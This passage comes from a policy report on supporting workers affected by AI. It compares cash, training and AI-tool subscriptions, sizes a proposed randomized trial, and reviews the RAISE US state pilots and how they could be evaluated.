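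| Cash for a year | $12,000 | About 833,000 |
| Industry-specific training | $20,000 | 500,000 |

Subscriptions reach about 50 times as many people as cash, but these totals include recipients whose lives would not improve. Some people given a subscription would already have a paid account, and others would never log in. Four million vouchers would be 20 times the number that American job centres now issue in a year, so good courses might fill up and providers might raise their prices. Cash reaches fewer people than anything except the expensive courses, but every recipient is certain to gain $12,000 while the payments last.

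The WorkAdvance trial found that industry-specific training raised earnings by an average of $1,900 in its second year. At that rate, training 500,000 people would add $950 million a year to their earnings. To match that total, each voucher would have to raise earnings by about $240 a year and each subscription by about $23.

The evidence for vouchers is discouraging even by that low standard, because offering training money to more people did not raise earnings in the largest American trial. Subscriptions are harder to judge, because the Danish study ruled out only pay effects larger than 2%, and $23 is far less than 2% of most people's earnings. We therefore can't tell from existing research whether mass subscriptions would be worth the money.

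### A trial of cash, training and tools

A government could learn more by comparing these kinds of help directly. It might recruit 8,000 low-paid workers and jobseekers and assign them at random to eight groups of 1,000. One group would get nothing extra, and the others would get cash, training, AI tools, or one of the four possible combinations of these. The cash might be $5,000 and the course might cost up to the same amount, so that neither looks better just because it costs more. The tools would include ten hours of paid practice and an approved account for three years.

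This design gets more information from each participant than three separate trials would. Half of the 8,000 people receive training, for example, so researchers can compare all 4,000 of them with the 4,000 who don't. They can also check whether training works better with tools or with cash to live on. A standard formula gives the smallest average difference that the trial could reliably detect:

Smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × spread of earnings × √(2 ÷ people in each group)

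If the standard deviation of earnings (a measure of how much they differ from person to person) is $25,000, comparing 4,000 people with 4,000 others could detect a difference of about $1,570 a year or more. Comparing two of the small groups could detect only differences of about $3,130 or more. The trial could therefore detect a gain from training in general as large as WorkAdvance's, but it might miss a modest difference between two packages. Detecting a gain of $23 would take more than 18 million people in each group, so no trial could show whether subscriptions for all pay off through wages alone.

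Researchers should also record whether people use AI at work and whether they change jobs or occupations. They can use tax and payroll records to track pay even when people stop answering surveys, though freelancers would still have to report their earnings. Follow-up should last at least three years, and preferably four or five for long courses, because gains from training take time to appear.

The help itself would cost about $43 million, or about 0.4% of a $10 billion programme. Schmidt Sciences, which describes its funding in *Advancing quantitative social science research on how new AI tools impact*, could possibly pay for the research. It supports experiments on AI in the workplace, has made worker displacement a priority for 2026 and lists Marinescu among its partners.

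A tool shared by a whole workplace needs a different test. A care home can't easily keep digital records for half its staff and paper records for the rest, so researchers would have to randomly select homes, rather than individual workers, to get the software first. The other homes could get it a year or two later.

If the law already entitles every employer to a programme, researchers can randomise the advertising instead. Equitable Growth's *Evaluating the Labor Market Effects of Short-Time Compensation in California* describes such a study. Short-time compensation pays part of an unemployment benefit to workers whose employer cuts their hours instead of laying them off. The researchers promote it to randomly chosen employers and compare their firms and workers with those of other employers. If promotion raised use from 5% to 15% of firms and saved one job per 100 workers across all the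 firms it targeted, the programme would have saved about ten jobs per 100 workers at the firms that joined because of the promotion. This assumes that the promotion affected jobs only by getting firms to join.

### What RAISE US plans in four states

The largest new American effort is RAISE US, a non-profit launched in June 2026 by Gina Raimondo, a Democrat and former commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a Republican and former governor of Indiana. *RAISE US, new group to help steer AI-era workforce* (Allen, 2026) reports that its commitments have since grown from about $500 million to over $735 million, towards a goal of $1 billion. The money comes from foundations and large companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that Raimondo wants to use states to test ideas that Congress can adopt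 later.

RAISE US is starting in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah, and each state will develop its own pilots, according to News From The States. In Arkansas, it supports an AI-powered website that directs students and jobseekers to courses and careers. Maryland will expand a service year for recent school leavers into health care and education, open a competitive fund for new ways to help people change careers, and help displaced workers start businesses. In all four states, RAISE US is working with governors on apprenticeships, short courses and incentives for employers to retrain staff, according to the National Governors Association's *NGA, RAISE US Announce $1 Million Partnership to Promote States’ Efforts*.

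These plans cover training and job changes better than they cover AI tools or cash. RAISE US will advise companies that want to retrain staff as AI changes their work, and Microsoft is already retraining its junior lawyers in this way. A care home with no AI would need money for software as well as advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Raimondo and her colleagues are not keen on a basic income. The pilots are therefore unlikely to compare training with unconditional cash. The corporate funders also have an interest in which policies look successful, though their money does not pay for the group's Policy Lab.

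The Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026) says the programmes will be judged by employment, earnings and advancement. Academic researchers will help test wage insurance and short-time compensation. These are good measures, but RAISE US would also need to track similar people who did not take part. Comparing the four states would not be enough, because they offer different help to different people in different job markets.

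Sam Manning, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, thinks pilots in states are a good way to find out what works for different workers. But the first findings are due at a governors' meeting in February 2027, only eight months after the launch. By then, RAISE US may know how many people enrolled and what went wrong, but not whether they will earn more in three years. More than 20 new governors will take office in 2027, so there will be pressure to copy programmes before the evidence is available.

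Random assignment would fit these pilots with few changes. *AV RFP Strengthening Evidence*, from Arnold Ventures, one of RAISE US's funders, calls randomised trials one of the strongest tools for finding out whether a programme works. Arkansas could invite some jobseekers to its website a few months before others. If Maryland received 2,000 suitable applications for 1,000 service-year places, it could choose participants by lottery and follow both groups through its payroll records.
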